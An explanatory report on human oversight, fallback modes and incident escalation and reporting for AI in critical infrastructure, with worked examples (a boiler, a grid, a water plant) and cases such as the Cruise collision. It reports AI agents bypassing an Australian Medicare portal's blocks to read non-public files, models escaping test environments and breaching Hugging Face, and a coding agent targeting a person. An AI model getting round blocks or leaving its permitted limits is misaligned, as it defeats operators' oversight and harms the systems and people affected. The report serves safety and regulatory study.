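The best case for human judgement comes from crises that nobody planned for. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in an unprecedented situation an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can reinterpret the situation, improvise and make moral judgements. After a storm, for example, a grid operator may have to choose between reconnecting a hospital whose generator is failing and a pumping station that supplies a whole town. The argument rests on crisis research, and they did not test people against AI. It is probably strongest for narrow models such as the boiler controller, since a general model may reason well about an event it has never seen, although even a general model cannot be held accountable to the public for who went without power.

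A crisis impairs human judgement too, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a stream of AI alerts can add to the overload. A human override may then come late or make matters worse.

Even a calm expert cannot react in time to the fastest failures, such as load imbalances that a grid must correct within milliseconds. People can still decide in advance which loads the system may disconnect and in what order.

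When the time available to respond falls between milliseconds and hours, engineers can often extend it enough for a person to act. In the boiler example, the fuel valve takes three seconds to close and stored heat adds another 0.2 bar. If an alarm sounds at 9.0 bar and a bad command raises the pressure by 0.1 bar per second, the operator has to start closing the valve by 9.5 bar to stay below 10, which leaves five seconds. If the equipment limits the AI so that pressure can rise by only 0.02 bar per second, the operator has until about 9.74 bar, or 37 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice the alarm, find the cause and press the button has formal authority to overrule the AI in both cases, but can use it in time only with the limit.

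### What research on overseers has found

The main research findings give little reason to expect that a trained, well-meaning person will catch the AI's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues conclude that overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and they report that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. The work they cite includes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI.

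Training and explanations are the usual remedies for automation bias, but research has found limits to both. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Tan, found that experts as well as beginners are prone to the bias and that training alone does not prevent it. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct, which weakens the case for an explanation screen as a safeguard. CISA recommends exploring explanation tools but leaves open whether they are adequate for operational technology.

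These findings suggest that operators should save human approval for decisions where a person adds something. Tan objects to requiring human review of every AI contribution, because a signature gives the result authority without making it correct. Tan tried an alternative on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, in which the work was divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that defined the wing's shape, and ordinary software accepted it after it passed 23 fixed checks. Conventional tools did the established calculations. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that they were precise enough fell short of a standard set beforehand, so the results went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically.

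The example shows how a person's attention can be directed to uncertain cases. However, it was a single study run by Tan, who does not claim that it made the work safer or faster. Fixed checks also catch only what someone thought to specify, so they are better suited to checking the shape of a wing than the restoration of a power grid.

The problem gets worse as operators lose skill, though CISA gives no figures for how quickly this happens. Operators at the ENEOS column used to adjust the valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift, but with the AI in control they may go months without adjusting them.

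A plant can restore some of that practice by having operators run the column by hand. If each of five operators did this for one shift a month, the AI would give up control for 40 hours, or about 5% of the time, and the plant would lose only roughly a twentieth of its steam savings. But routine shifts would not prepare anyone for a rare emergency, so Sharma and Pursiainen are right to call for substantial investment in simulators and exercises as well.

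### How automation changes the expected harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate how often an AI system fails from how often a failure gets through to do harm. Their formula for the expected loss from each decision is

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm when the system runs at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails, and that the level of automation does not affect how often it fails.

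Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 switching actions a year on a local power grid. One in 100 is wrong, and each wrong action that goes ahead costs €200,000. If the system acts without review, every failure causes harm, and the expected loss is

0.01 × 1 × €200,000 = €2,000 per action,

or €2 million a year. A reviewer who stops 80% of the wrong actions cuts this to €400,000. A hurried reviewer who stops only 30% leaves a loss of €1.4 million.

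The formula leaves out harm that the reviewer causes. Say the reviewer also rejects 2% of the correct actions, and each of these costs €5,000 in delay. That adds about €100,000 a year. The table includes this cost and also shows what happens if the supplier makes the AI ten times more reliable:

| | 1% of actions wrong | 0.1% of actions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | €2.0 million | €0.20 million |
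| Reviewer stops 80% of errors | €0.5 million | €0.14 million |
| Reviewer stops 30% of errors | €1.5 million | €0.24 million |

With the more reliable system, the hurried reviewer does slightly more harm than good, even before counting their salary. If a wrong action could cost €20 million instead, either reviewer would be well worth having. So as AI becomes more reliable, the case for reviewing minor actions weakens much sooner than the case for reviewing dangerous ones.

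Comparing designs with the formula also requires a score for automation, A. Srivastava and Sah rate who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure, then use the worst of the three ratings as A. A system that needs human approval scores 0.5 for decisions, but if its failures are very hard to detect and score 0.9, A is 0.9. This reflects the critics' point that formal approval means little if the person cannot see the error. A drawback is that a system with one serious weakness scores the same as a system with three.

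The main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. People had the power to stop the system and eventually did. If the losses built up evenly, stopping it after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

Srivastava and Sah estimate, using assumed probabilities, that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from the size of the one loss that occurred, but a single event is not enough to establish that probability. The formula is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but an operator has to measure its own failure rate and its reviewers' performance before relying on the result.

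### What makes the power real

An overseer needs enough **competence** to recognise a bad decision and do something better. For the boiler, this means knowing how the model tends to fail and being able to run the plant by hand. Gaube and colleagues stress that companies must assign the role deliberately and provide suitable training. A company should not assume that whoever sits nearest the screen is overseeing the AI.

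The overseer needs some information that does not come from the AI, for the same reason that the protection system needs its own sensor. A second, independent gauge may help more than a long explanation of the model's reasoning. Alarms should also be few enough to investigate. CISA notes that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The operator needs enough **time** to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before the plant passes the point of no return. If operators take 20 seconds in a drill and the process allows only five, the company has to slow the AI down or give the power to overrule it to a run-time monitor. The company also has to account for the operator's other work at that moment.

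None of this helps if the overseer is afraid to act. The written procedure should let the operator on shift stop the AI without asking anyone, and managers should accept mistaken stops as a normal part of running the system. Restarting it can require a second person's approval, because there is usually more time for that decision.

A company can then test whether the power to overrule the AI works by planting errors among the AI's proposals, while blocking them from reaching the equipment. If a reviewer catches 29 planted errors in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses no more than about 10% of errors of that kind. In the grid example, with ten real errors a year, 29 real errors would take almost three years to occur. The planted errors should arrive during ordinary shifts, including busy ones, because reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than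 usual.

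## What happens when something goes wrong?

Stopping the boiler model at 3 a.m. may end the danger within a minute. Somebody then has to decide whether the model may run again, and the law may require a report to the authorities. Escalation therefore has three stages, which run on very different clocks:

- **Fallback** takes milliseconds to minutes. Equipment or a person puts the system into a safer mode.
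- **Internal decisions** take hours. Managers and engineers work out what happened, decide whether the AI stays out of service and warn others who use it.
- **Reports to authorities** take days. A regulator can then investigate and alert other operators.

| Approach | Fallback | Internal decisions | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Whatever the case argues for | Correct the case when field data disproves a claim | Not covered |
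| Functional safety | Safe state and response time, in detail | Record how often the protection acts | Left to national law |
| Aviation guidance | Degraded modes and the pilot | Review of monitoring data | Existing aviation law, usually within 72 hours in Europe |
| EU AI Act | A stop that leads to a safe state | Deployer suspends use and tells the provider | 2 to 15 days |
| CISA guidance | Return to non-AI systems | Incident plans | No duty |
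| Guidance on AI agents | Automatic pause or cut-off | Drills, severity scores and evidence | Voluntary |
| Developers' policies | Not covered for plants | Capability triggers and named decision-makers | Left to state and EU law |

The links between the stages are often missing. If a run-time monitor disconnects the boiler model at 2 a.m. and the conventional controller holds the pressure, the operator may switch the model back on at 2:10. The fallback has worked, but unless a written rule requires each disconnection to be referred to an engineer, the same fault can return the next night. If the monitor fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a fault that recurs every night has about a 31% chance of getting past the monitor at least once in a year.

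Authorities may not hear about a problem because the company that sees it isn't always the one that must report it. The EU AI Act addresses this by requiring deployers to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. In the United States, the division of responsibilities is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists dividing them among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

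### Three kinds of fallback

CISA's guidance has plants return to conventional automation or manual control. This suits plants that had a working controller before adopting AI, but the old controller must be ready when the switch happens. Suppose the model is holding the fuel valve 62% open while the standby controller is still set to 40%. Switching over would suddenly cut the opening by about a third. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller continuously track the valve's actual position. Manual control also requires operators who have kept up their skills.

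A driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip has no old controller to return to, so it has to stop safely. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3 a human driver must be ready to take over, and at level 4 the car has to reach this state by itself. Stopping in the lane is quick but risks a collision from behind. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires driving further with the fault.

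An aircraft can't stop in flight, so designers give it degraded modes that remove functions in steps. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, computers normally keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft. If the computers lose reliable data, they switch to a mode with fewer protections, and in the most basic mode the stick moves the control surfaces directly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the change of mode removed the stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

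A boiler is an easier case because shutting it down is usually safe. For a power grid, a complete shutdown is the accident operators are trying to prevent, so a grid needs degraded modes more like an aircraft's.

### The Cruise collision

A fallback can also cause harm when it works as designed. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

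1. The taxi braked hard but hit the woman and came to a stop with her underneath.
2. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car.
3. For that type of collision, the design called for pulling over out of traffic. The taxi drove off at up to about 7 miles per hour and dragged her roughly 20 feet.
4. The software detected that a wheel was behaving abnormally, and the taxi stopped for good.

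The woman survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's sensors had briefly picked up her legs but that the software had not tracked her correctly. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but this fallback lacked a safety condition requiring the car to confirm that nobody was underneath it before moving. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash. Other operators can learn from this to analyze the hazards of the fallback as well as those of the AI, including cases where the system has misidentified why it needs the fallback.

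Cruise then handled the disclosure badly. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and rely on it to disclose the dragging. Internet problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's written crash report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, left it out too.

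California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the manoeuvre from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A list of required contents would have helped, such as everything the vehicle did until it finally stopped, with the complete video attached. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because Cruise was in contact with regulators within a day. Quinn Emanuel blamed, among other things, poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, which a reporting form cannot fix.

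### Triggers, decision-makers and warnings from vendors

The capability thresholds in AI developers' policies are some of the clearest internal triggers. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also name the body that decides what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and specify documents such as capability reports. But each plan focuses on the company's own response. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for several cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control and then does nothing more.

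Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, reach a compatible result using a different method. They compare developers' policies with China's four-phase framework for emergencies and find that the core of the policies matches the prevention and monitoring phases. The core therefore does not cover the phases that follow an accident.

A plant needs triggers specific to its own operations. For the boiler, the rule might be that the shift supervisor records every disconnection, and that after two in a week the safety engineer decides by the end of the shift whether the model stays off. The rule should also name a deputy for when the safety engineer is away.

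Warnings achieve little unless someone is required to act on them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The models later breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Often only the vendor can connect faults at different sites. If it has no duty to warn operators, 30 plants that use the same model may each have to discover the same fault. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act must correct it immediately and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. American operators have only CISA's voluntary guidance, so they need a contract clause that requires the vendor to warn them.

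Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans before a crisis, and an authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because published triggers limit their options. An operator could still exchange plans with its own supplier. This could reveal conflicts that neither plan shows alone, such as a supplier intending to withdraw a faulty model within an hour when the plant's plan assumes a week's notice.

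### The October 2026 US guidance

The most detailed American document on incidents that AI agents cause themselves is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for highly capable AI, and sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready |
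| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

In the preparation stage, organisations should give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use infrastructure where possible, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and should write a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and enforce it automatically. Preparations for staff include severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report problems.

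An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies note that an incident could involve an agent manipulating physical actuators, the devices that move things like valves.

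The definition excludes actions an attacker instructed the agent to take, for instance through text hidden in a document. It probably also excludes many ordinary malfunctions. If the boiler model opens the fuel valve too far but stays within its permissions, it has made a dangerous mistake without bypassing any control. A plant therefore needs its own rules for such failures. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work, so for now two companies could score the same event differently.

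### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm. The table compares them with those in two American state laws and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an established regime for banks and other financial companies.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
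| EU AI Act | Provider | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier model developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
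| DORA | Financial company | Major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and 24 hours after learning of it, with fuller reports later |

The European deadlines are upper limits, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and its first report may be incomplete. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes before informing the authorities. A supplier can take the boiler model offline, but should not retrain the only copy. For infrastructure, these duties start in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

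A disruption must be irreversible as well as serious to trigger the two-day deadline. If an AI system causes a six-hour power cut, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because power was restored. If a patient at home died because a ventilator lost power, the ten-day deadline would apply instead. Under Article 73, providers of infrastructure AI that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

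The two state laws require the developer of the general model to report to the state, but not to warn a water company that uses the model. DORA is better suited to a fast-moving event because a company can report early and give a more accurate account later. It requires a short notice first, an intermediate report within another 72 hours and a final report a month later.

### The Medicare portal

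Slow reporting was the main failure in the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website. The dates come mostly from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports.

1. **18 June:** OpenAI researchers used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The portal for Medicare statistics repeatedly blocked it. The agent found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.
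2. **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovered the activity while reviewing earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face breach.
3. **10 September:** OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September.
4. **15 September:** Services Australia told the national cyber security centre. The responsible minister heard at the end of that week, and the prime minister at the weekend.
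5. **22 September:** Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details.
6. **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach and a review.

No evidence had emerged by then that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. Albanese still called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

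The news took 84 days to reach the government. OpenAI did not know for about the first 58 days, a failure of detection that no reporting deadline can fix. For the other 26 or so, it knew but kept investigating because it wanted to give the agencies a complete account. A two-step rule like DORA's is designed to prevent this kind of delay. Another 12 days passed before the agency asked OpenAI a question, so the agency needed an escalation procedure too.

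Probably none of the AI laws in the table would have forced an earlier report. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the European market, and this was an internal research model. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the report would have gone to California anyway. The event looks like a clear control incident under the new American guidance, whose practices include coordinating with affected parties, but those practices are voluntary.

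Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review on 10 November. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), sensibly treats companies' reporting duties and the government's own escalation arrangements separately, since both reporting and escalation were slow.

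### A stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew on rules from health, finance, aviation and AI law to build a sequence of eight criteria:

1. **Causation:** Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. **Scope:** Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
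3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate even without confirmed harm.
4. **Pattern:** Do earlier incidents within a set period share the same root cause? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm:** Is the harm of a recognised type, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
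6. **Spread:** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The sequence classifies each incident as "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (information or support should be shared) or "discard". The researchers applied it to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected.

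| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use an AI coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised deepfakes on a huge scale | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a person who rejected its work | Alert |
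| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| An army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

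The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as the spying campaign, but less well where its role was unclear or indirect. The school shooting case failed the causation test because the AI system was a possible source of warning and had not caused the attack. This exclusion is a weakness for studying escalation, because the alleged failure in that case was a failure to escalate.

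Gradual harms were also difficult to assess. The deepfakes and the psychological harm counted as severe only when the researchers grouped many small cases together. Even then, neither met the scale's description of level 4 in any single category of harm, so escalating them depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

Gomez and colleagues trace the misses to four habits that they also find in existing laws:

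- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm. The developer may see the theft and never learn what the thief did next.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Grok produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at its peak, and any one of them might have scored as minor. DORA requires financial companies to combine IT incidents that share a root cause.
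- **Using thresholds that are untestable or extreme.** Developers have no practical way to measure an "infringement of fundamental rights". SB 53's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, are easy to measure but miss a great deal. DORA uses moderate figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.
- **Looking for single events.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week show risk factors for serious mental distress while using ChatGPT. Such a harm has no start date and no single incident to report.

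The researchers explain that triggers depend on definitions, which in turn depend on data. A rule about "a rise in near misses" is useless if plants define near misses differently or don't record them. The researchers also point out that AI developers see most hazards first but have the least reason to report them, which is a good reason to make reporting mandatory.

The study is limited because the same team designed the criteria and judged the results, and none of the ten cases involved AI running physical equipment. More importantly for the choice of triggers, all ten were notable incidents. Without ordinary, harmless events, the test can reveal incidents the criteria miss but can't measure how many false alarms they would raise.

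### Where to set the trigger

Other fields set a low threshold for reporting or investigating incidents. The World Health Organization's rules require notification of even a single case of smallpox, and international aviation rules call for investigating near-misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires reports of near-misses. A low threshold would have covered the Medicare breach, and it gives investigators many more events to learn from than accidents alone.

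Low triggers also cause problems. Mengesha notes that false positives damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. An agency that receives 100 reports a day but can read only 20 will leave some urgent ones waiting.

The boiler shows how the two errors trade off. Say its protection system normally activates twice a year, and a faulty model triples that to six. If activations are independent, the choice of trigger gives these results:

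| Activations in a year that trigger a report | False alarm in a normal year | Faulty model detected within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 98% |
| 4 | 14% | 85% |
| 6 | 2% | 55% |

No trigger setting works well at a single plant. If ten plants use the same model and pool their counts, they would expect 20 activations in a normal year and 60 if the fault affects them all. A trigger at 35 would give a false alarm in well under 1% of years and detect the fault more than 99% of the time. For gradual harms, Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing on categories, monitoring them continuously and escalating when the rate leaves its normal range. Pooling requires a vendor or regulator to collect the counts.

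Much of the conflict also disappears if each stage has its own trigger. Fallback should trigger very easily where switching to a conventional controller has little downside, and the plant should log every activation. Managers can review patterns each week. Regulators could receive minor events in a monthly batch and dangerous ones immediately, through a channel staffed day and night.

If handling a minor report costs €400 in staff time and an accident costs €2 million, reporting pays for itself if at least one report in 5,000 prevents an accident. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI in critical operations. To estimate it, researchers would need complete logs of fallbacks, overrides and protection activations from many plants, including the uneventful months, along with the causes and what each plant changed in response. They could then test several reporting triggers on the same logs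 and count the serious events each would have flagged in time, the harmless ones it would have sent to the regulator, and the hours staff would have spent reading them.

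## One water plant under each framework

A hypothetical plant filters river water for a town and adds chlorine to kill the remaining microbes. A trained model sets the chlorine dose every five minutes, and a conventional controller keeps the dose within fixed limits. K-water's models set chemical doses in South Korea at similar intervals. The plant's figures are invented, but the legal limits, measuring rules and past incidents are real.

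Part of the chlorine reacts with substances in the water. The rest, called the residual, protects the water in the pipes. At this plant the water normally uses up 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L), so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves the target residual of 1.0 mg/L. An online analyser measures the residual, and the model raises the dose if the reading falls. The controller keeps the dose between 1.5 and 4.0 mg/L.

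### The limits on chlorine

At a US plant like this one, the disinfectant residual entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)* adopts the federal upper limit of 4.0 mg/L. Regulators compare a yearly average with that limit, so a short peak does not break it. J. J. Keller's *General requirements* reprints a rule that allows plants to exceed the limit temporarily to protect health.

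Chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products, which have their own limits. J. J. Keller's *Maximum contaminant levels for disinfection byproducts* lists 0.080 mg/L for trihalomethanes and 0.060 mg/L for haloacetic acids. A plant therefore cannot add plenty of chlorine just to be safe.

Too little chlorine is the more urgent danger. Federal tables imply that in water at 10 °C and pH 7.5, chlorine takes 134 minutes to inactivate 99.9% of the parasite *Giardia* at 1.0 mg/L, and more than five hours at 0.4 mg/L. Plants with filters can rely less on chlorine because filters remove many of the parasites. In 2021 a power failure stopped the chlorine pumps at a plant in County Wexford, Ireland. The Irish Times' *Water treatment incident that left 46 people ill was prolonged* (2022) reports that staff were slow to notice.

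### A drift that hides itself

Suppose the analyser starts to read low, losing another 2% of the true value each day. The model sees a shortfall and adds chlorine until the reading is back at 1.0:

| Day | Analyser reading (mg/L) | True residual (mg/L) | Dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 34 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 4.0 (the cap) |

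For a month, control room operators see a perfect reading. A high-chlorine alarm set at 2.5 mg/L would not sound if it used the same analyser, even with the true residual at 3.0 mg/L.

Ordinary controllers make the same mistake. A supplier's white paper on Water Online describes a site where iron deposits fouled the sensor. A second sensor, used only for monitoring, showed the true chlorine residual rising about 10% in each operating cycle while the control system added chlorine to correct a nonexistent shortfall.

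A faster version happened in Scotland in October 2018. *Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, a report by Scotland's drinking water regulator (DWQR), describes a scaling error that turned a correct chlorine measurement of 0.7 mg/L into a signal of zero. The controller then dosed at its maximum for about 18 hours, and the chlorine residual may have reached 3.5 mg/L. The operator who visited did not realise how the lost signal would affect dosing and asked the control centre to suppress further alarms.

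Taking the AI out of control would not end such a fault if the fallback controller read the same analyser.

### What would reveal the drift

The most dependable check is to take a sample by hand and test it separately. eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* requires plants to calibrate continuous analysers against such a sample at least every five days, or to follow a state-approved protocol. *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009), a US Environmental Protection Agency procedure, requires a comparison at least once a week. The analyser must agree with the sample to within 0.1 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger.

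In the example, the analyser passes on day 7 with an error of 14% and fails on day 14 with an error of 28%. By then the town has been drinking water with up to 1.39 mg/L of chlorine. Some people may taste chlorine at that level, but it exceeds no limit.

The same procedure recommends an extra sample when readings drift without explanation. That trigger would never fire here, because the model keeps the reading steady and the drift appears in the dose instead. By day 17 the plant is adding 2.5 mg/L to get a reading of 1.0, as if the water were using up 50% more chlorine than usual. An alarm on the gap between dose and reading would need no new equipment. Muddy river water can also widen the gap, so staff could treat the alarm only as a reason to take a sample.

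Hand samples also have weaknesses. At Glassford, the handheld meter could not read above 2.2 mg/L, and the water may have contained much more.

### The safety case

A safety case would be voluntary for the water plant. AMLAS covers the model if its developers trained it on labelled examples. UL 4600 does not apply because it is for vehicles. Before deployment, the developers would have to state that the model relies on an accurate analyser.

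A case for the model alone could stop there. The drift would not contradict it, because the model responds correctly to the number it receives. A case for the whole plant, built with York's SACE method, would have to treat a drifting analyser as a hazard and show how staff would detect the drift in time. The developers could offer the weekly sample and the dose alarm as evidence. If they claimed that the analyser stays within 15%, the failed check on day 14 would disprove the claim, and they would have to correct the case. They would also have to name the person who may take control of the dose from the model.

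### Functional safety

IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, are voluntary too, but they cover this kind of plant. Like the boiler model, the dosing model is at Level C in TR 5469. Engineers would want the high-chlorine trip to have its own analyser, to avoid a common-cause failure.

Two analysers of the same type may not be independent enough. DWQR's *Acharacle WTW Overdose of Chlorine* reports that in 2012 the works at Acharacle in Scotland ran out of the carbon dioxide that kept the pH of the water reaching its analysers steady, and the chlorine measurement became unreliable. Storm damage had already disabled the automatic shutdown. Two analysers that work on different principles would be better. Wendelken and colleagues note that amperometric analysers, which measure an electric current, are sensitive to pH, flow and temperature, though most designs compensate for this.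 Analysers that use a colour-changing reagent have different weaknesses.

The cap on the dose is stronger still, since it does not depend on a chlorine reading. Even if the water used up no chlorine, a dose of 4.0 mg/L could not leave a residual above 4.0 mg/L. But the cap assumes that the flow meter and pump are accurate. If either is not, a pump too small to overdose the water badly would help. DWQR found that the pumps at Glassford were oversized.

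The cap also hides the problem, because nothing trips while the residual is stuck at 3.0 mg/L. The town could drink water with three times the intended chlorine for weeks. More layers help only if staff maintain them. At another Scottish works in 2024, six of seven relevant controls did not work effectively during one incident. DWQR's *Incident Assessment Alligin WTW* attributes this partly to shutdown settings that staff had left too low after maintenance.

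### The aviation method, for comparison only

EASA's guidance does not apply to water plants. If it were applied to this one, it would require an operating domain that covers the river's temperature, pH, cloudiness and flow, and the largest analyser error the model can tolerate. An input monitor would probably miss the drift, because a steady reading of 1.0 is the model's most normal input.

Learning assurance would contribute most before deployment. If developers had trained the model on years of records from a fouled sensor, such as the one in the Water Online paper, the model would have learned from wrong measurements. Comparing those records with hand samples from the same years could expose the error. None of the other approaches looks as closely at where the training data came from.

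### Duties on the supplier and the water company

If the plant were in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules could cover the model from December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines set several conditions that must all be met. The first is that the model is intended as a safety component. A supplier could argue that its model only saves chemicals, but this argument is weaker than it was for the boiler because a wrong dose can make people ill.

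If the model is high-risk, the provider's risk analysis would surely have to cover drift in the analyser's readings, but the Act sets no limit for the error. CISA's advice to check AI outputs against other sensors addresses this fault more directly.

On day 14 the company probably doesn't have to tell anyone outside about the drift, because the drift has broken no limit and hurt no one. It should still tell the supplier, because other plants may run the same model with the same analyser. US plants must, however, tell the state by the end of the next business day if the residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. After an overdose at Dingle in Ireland, the council didn't tell the health service until the following day, and Radio Kerry's *EPA investigates disinfectant overdose Kerry water treatment plant* reports that the environmental regulator criticised the delay.

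### The results side by side

| Approach and its force | Safety conditions | Authority | Escalation | Gap if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking-water rules: binding in the US | Chlorine limits; regular checks of the analyser | State-qualified operators | Hand samples if the analyser fails; report of a low residual | Nothing on the model's training, updates or logs |
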